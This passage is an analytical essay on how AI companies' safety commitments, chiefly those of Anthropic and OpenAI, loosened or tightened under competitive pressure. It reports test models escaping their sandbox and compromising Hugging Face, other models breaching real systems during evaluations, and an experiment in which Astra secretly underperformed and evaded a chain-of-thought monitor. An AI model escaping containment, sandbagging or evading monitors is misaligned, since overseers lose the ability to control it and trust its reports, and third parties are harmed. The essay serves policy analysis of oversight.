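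Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to the world depends on all developers, so if the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Slashdot. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

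Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The statement counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company described the textbook form of erosion and explained why it rejected that option.

The argument from competition is reasonable, but it assumes that rivals would carry on regardless and that the company that stops is more careful than they are. Every leading company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. The argument also concerns only relative risk, and the most careful company in a race may still be building something too dangerous to build. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons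 with competitors.

### The critics' case

In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the competitive pressure they now cite. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, and says that all of them "succumb to the incentives". If he is right, each company's speed adds to the pressure on the others, which creates another reinforcing loop, so competition is not simply an outside force, as the term p was in the worked example. Anthropic says it is working for regulation, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

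Critics on online forums have an older complaint, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it then did. These assurances were never part of the scaling policy, so they are harder to check.

The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, says that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

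The statement does not specify which pledges it means. "Quietly" is a fair description of version 2.2, which changed a footnote, but a poor one of version 3.0, which the company announced in a public post and defended in the press. The signatories range from people who want AI development stopped to people who want it faster, so although they agree that Anthropic is unsafe, they may disagree about what it should have done. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised the weakened commitments but still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

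### How well the archetype fits

Anthropic's board unanimously approved the February change, and Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft, so the change was not slow, unnoticed drift. The old standard remains as a recommendation to the industry, which keeps the gap visible, unlike the one in the worked example. Anthropic has to report the gap but no longer has to stop until it closes.

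Whether Anthropic changed the goal because of new information about its purpose depends on what that purpose was. Learning that rivals and governments would not follow is relevant if the goal was to reduce the total risk from AI, but not if it was to ensure that Anthropic itself never built something it couldn't make safe. The company had not found the safeguards unnecessary, since it still recommends them to everyone. The difficulty was not entirely new either, because by its own account Anthropic recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later levels alone, and hoped that governments would help by then. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful companies pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". On balance, the change looks more like giving way to expected pressure than learning that the standard was wrong.

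The evidence on corrective action is better for the company. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security projects on its Roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters almost three months early. But Anthropic chooses these goals itself, and its safeguards have to keep up with its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Cotra's summary, that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. At that pace, a safeguard that takes a year to build must be ready for models that would once have been two years away, so safeguard work that continued at the same rate would fall behind. Outsiders can't easily judge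 whether the safeguards are keeping up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations, in which lowering a hopeless goal improved performance, support only part of what Anthropic did. The Roadmap resembles the simulated managers' method because its goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and the company sets new ones as it meets them. The simulations don't support Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic says its binding requirements motivated people, unlike the hopeless goals in the simulations. It also has no schedule for restoring the commitment, whereas the simulated managers raised their goal again.

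It is still unknown whether the standard will return when the pressure eases, because the race has not let up. Anthropic's promise to delay in two situations amounts to a partial promise to restore the standard, although Anthropic decides when those situations apply. A shared limit could ease the pressure sooner. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This proposal has the same if-then form as Anthropic's 2023 promise, but rivals would make the commitment too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned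 that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

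## OpenAI's competitor clause, its 2026 training pause, and other companies

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

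The competitor clause applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
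- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to back this up.

When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it mentioned only rivals that release such a system, so the clause is broader than the announcement suggested. Fortune (2025) reports that it drew criticism straight away.

OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse, because if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's refusal prevents little and still inconveniences legitimate users. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because a rival's model escaping its test environment does not make it safer for OpenAI's to escape. OpenAI treats these as separate dangers elsewhere in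 the framework, but the clause covers both.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, takes into account the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a careless rival could influence a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far. It would have to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and its announcements about Astra, the hardest test of the framework to date, describe only stricter safeguards.

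### When every company watches the others

The worked example shows what could happen if every company adopted such a rule. Suppose several identical companies face the same pressure of 2 points a month, and each moves its goal towards the others' average performance. Because they all perform equally well, that average equals each company's own performance, so the equations are the same as for the floating goal. Every company's standard then falls by 1.5 points a month, even though each can truthfully say it is keeping pace with the industry.

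OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires the company to stay ahead of the rival on safety, but a small lead doesn't help much. If each company aims for 4 points above the others' performance, the standards still fall by 1.25 points a month. The margin has to be 24 points to stop the fall, which is the same as the gap that remained under the fixed goal.

Real companies differ, and they can't all be more protective than one another. If they all followed the clause exactly, safety standards would stop falling just above those of the least careful developer. That minimum may not be demanding, given that the best grade in the AI Safety Index was a C+.

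The condition about overall risk should be a stronger limit, but small increases could still add up because OpenAI would measure each one from a baseline that the rival had already raised. If several companies took turns and each adjustment raised the risk by 2%, 35 adjustments would double it. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old requirements if the rival improves.

### The breach and the pause

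OpenAI went in the other direction in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that in July, models OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment where they ran, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped at least three times in three weeks, during tests with deliberately lowered safeguards.

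Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that Astra, a different model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks |
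| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level |
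| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's corrective action. OpenAI isolated its research systems from the internet and from each other, which it reports caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also built a new monitoring system, in which automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

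OpenAI also seems to have applied the threshold honestly, because the evidence for a Critical rating was mixed and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have emphasized the results against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, without guidance from the experts supervising it. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges.

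### Writing the standard on arrival

The safeguards that the Critical label required are less clear, because in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them. Under the framework, the company had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had done so. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI seems not to have published an update before Astra's release. It was still planning one in August, and the system card rates Astra under the existing framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the update, so it did not strictly break a promise.

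It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting. It stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules but let other Astra training and testing continue. It specified the safeguards during August, and its leaders then found them sufficient, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI can reasonably argue that this satisfied the rule. But a company that writes its standard in the same weeks that its model needs to meet it may be tempted to set the standard at whatever it has managed to build. If the standard was unspecified before, the company can do this without lowering it.

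One way to judge is by how good the safeguards were, and the results are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, with especially hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

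However, Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's cases but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several other experiments. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had little time and did not test whether Astra would succeed.

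OpenAI published these findings itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026) points out that they come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, as with Anthropic, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards are keeping up with the models.

### Two causes at once

The Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to act, so the framework doesn't deserve credit for the pause. In September, OpenAI tied the two-week training pause to the breach. A spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) the same explanation for the delay to Astra, saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". But in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the wider changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

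The Critical threshold is a more plausible cause of what OpenAI did on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a halt to Astra work that did not meet the stricter rules. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, having previously required monitoring only for training and tests. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would also have paused training if its models had never escaped.

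OpenAI still compares somewhat favourably with NASA. After serious debris damage in 1988, NASA kept flying and never did a thorough hazard analysis of the foam. OpenAI paused training, looked for the weaknesses and changed its systems. But the breach hit another company and became public, whereas a foam strike meant only some repairs for NASA. We would learn more from how OpenAI treats a near miss that nobody outside the company notices.

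The pause was also short. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical, which shows that the company will accept a delay of a few weeks. A safeguard that took a year to build would be a much harder test, especially if rivals did not pause.

Rivals did carry on. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, although it had discovered that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Those safeguards may have worked, but OpenAI's pause did not lead its main competitor to pause too. Companies may find it easier to match a rival's lower standards than its higher ones. The competitor clause lets OpenAI require less when a rival does less, but doesn't oblige it to require more when a rival does more. The standard at the British bank moved in the same one-sided way.

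Evidence conflicts on whether the effort has lasted. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's regular protections. This is a good sign, though it is OpenAI's own account.

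### Google DeepMind and the wider industry

Google DeepMind's framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also described its risk assessments in more detail, including how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, which seems to strengthen the framework. The sharper definitions could strengthen or weaken it. If they are narrower, they will trigger the strictest rules less often, but some of the cases they exclude may never have needed those rules.

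The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised four companies over their promises to pause. That makes a shared cause, such as competition, seem more likely, though some may still have had good reasons.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for industry-wide drift in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In all of these they find production pressure, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, barriers that keep warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who have lost their independence. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the safety certification that the US regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies likewise write and enforce their own safety policies.

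This is mostly analogy, as Barkett and colleagues admit. Like Marais and Leveson, they rely on past disasters. They also concede that "consistency is not proof" and that companies might revise their policies because they are learning.

Their most concrete example from AI is the Hugging Face breach, which fits only partly. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist explains that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. That looks like false assurance. But if OpenAI had normalized such escapes, it would probably have explained the breach away and carried on, and it didn't.

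Barkett and colleagues propose gathering evidence by collecting the revisions to companies' policies and checking what each one followed. If companies are learning, the changes should track new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should track competitive events and the wording should become more permissive. The cases here are mixed. Anthropic defended its February change partly by citing competitors, and OpenAI's clause provides for them in advance, but OpenAI's tightening in August followed a breach and a worrying test result.

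A handful of revisions can't settle the matter, and rivals release models so often that almost any revision will follow a competitive event. The test would be more convincing if the people judging whether each revision was stricter or looser did not know its date.

### Outside anchors

An anchor is fully independent of the companies only if outsiders have a say in setting the standard as well as enforcing it.

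The EU's AI Act is the strongest candidate on enforcement. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies still supply some of the content of the standards they must meet. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian transparency law, and draws on relevant parts of its own Preparedness Framework. A regulator that holds a company to such a document can punish violations, but may find it harder to object to revisions.

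The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is a weaker anchor because companies can presumably withdraw from it. A proposed industry standards body might do more to stop companies from undercutting one another. But if its members base the standards on what most of them can already manage, the whole industry will have a floating goal. The standards would be more independent if people who don't build models helped write them before any company had a model that needed to pass.

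Independent assessors can help with the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors could provide what NASA's managers lacked before Columbia, an analysis by people who had no launch date to meet. But measuring performance accurately does not stop a company from changing its standards.
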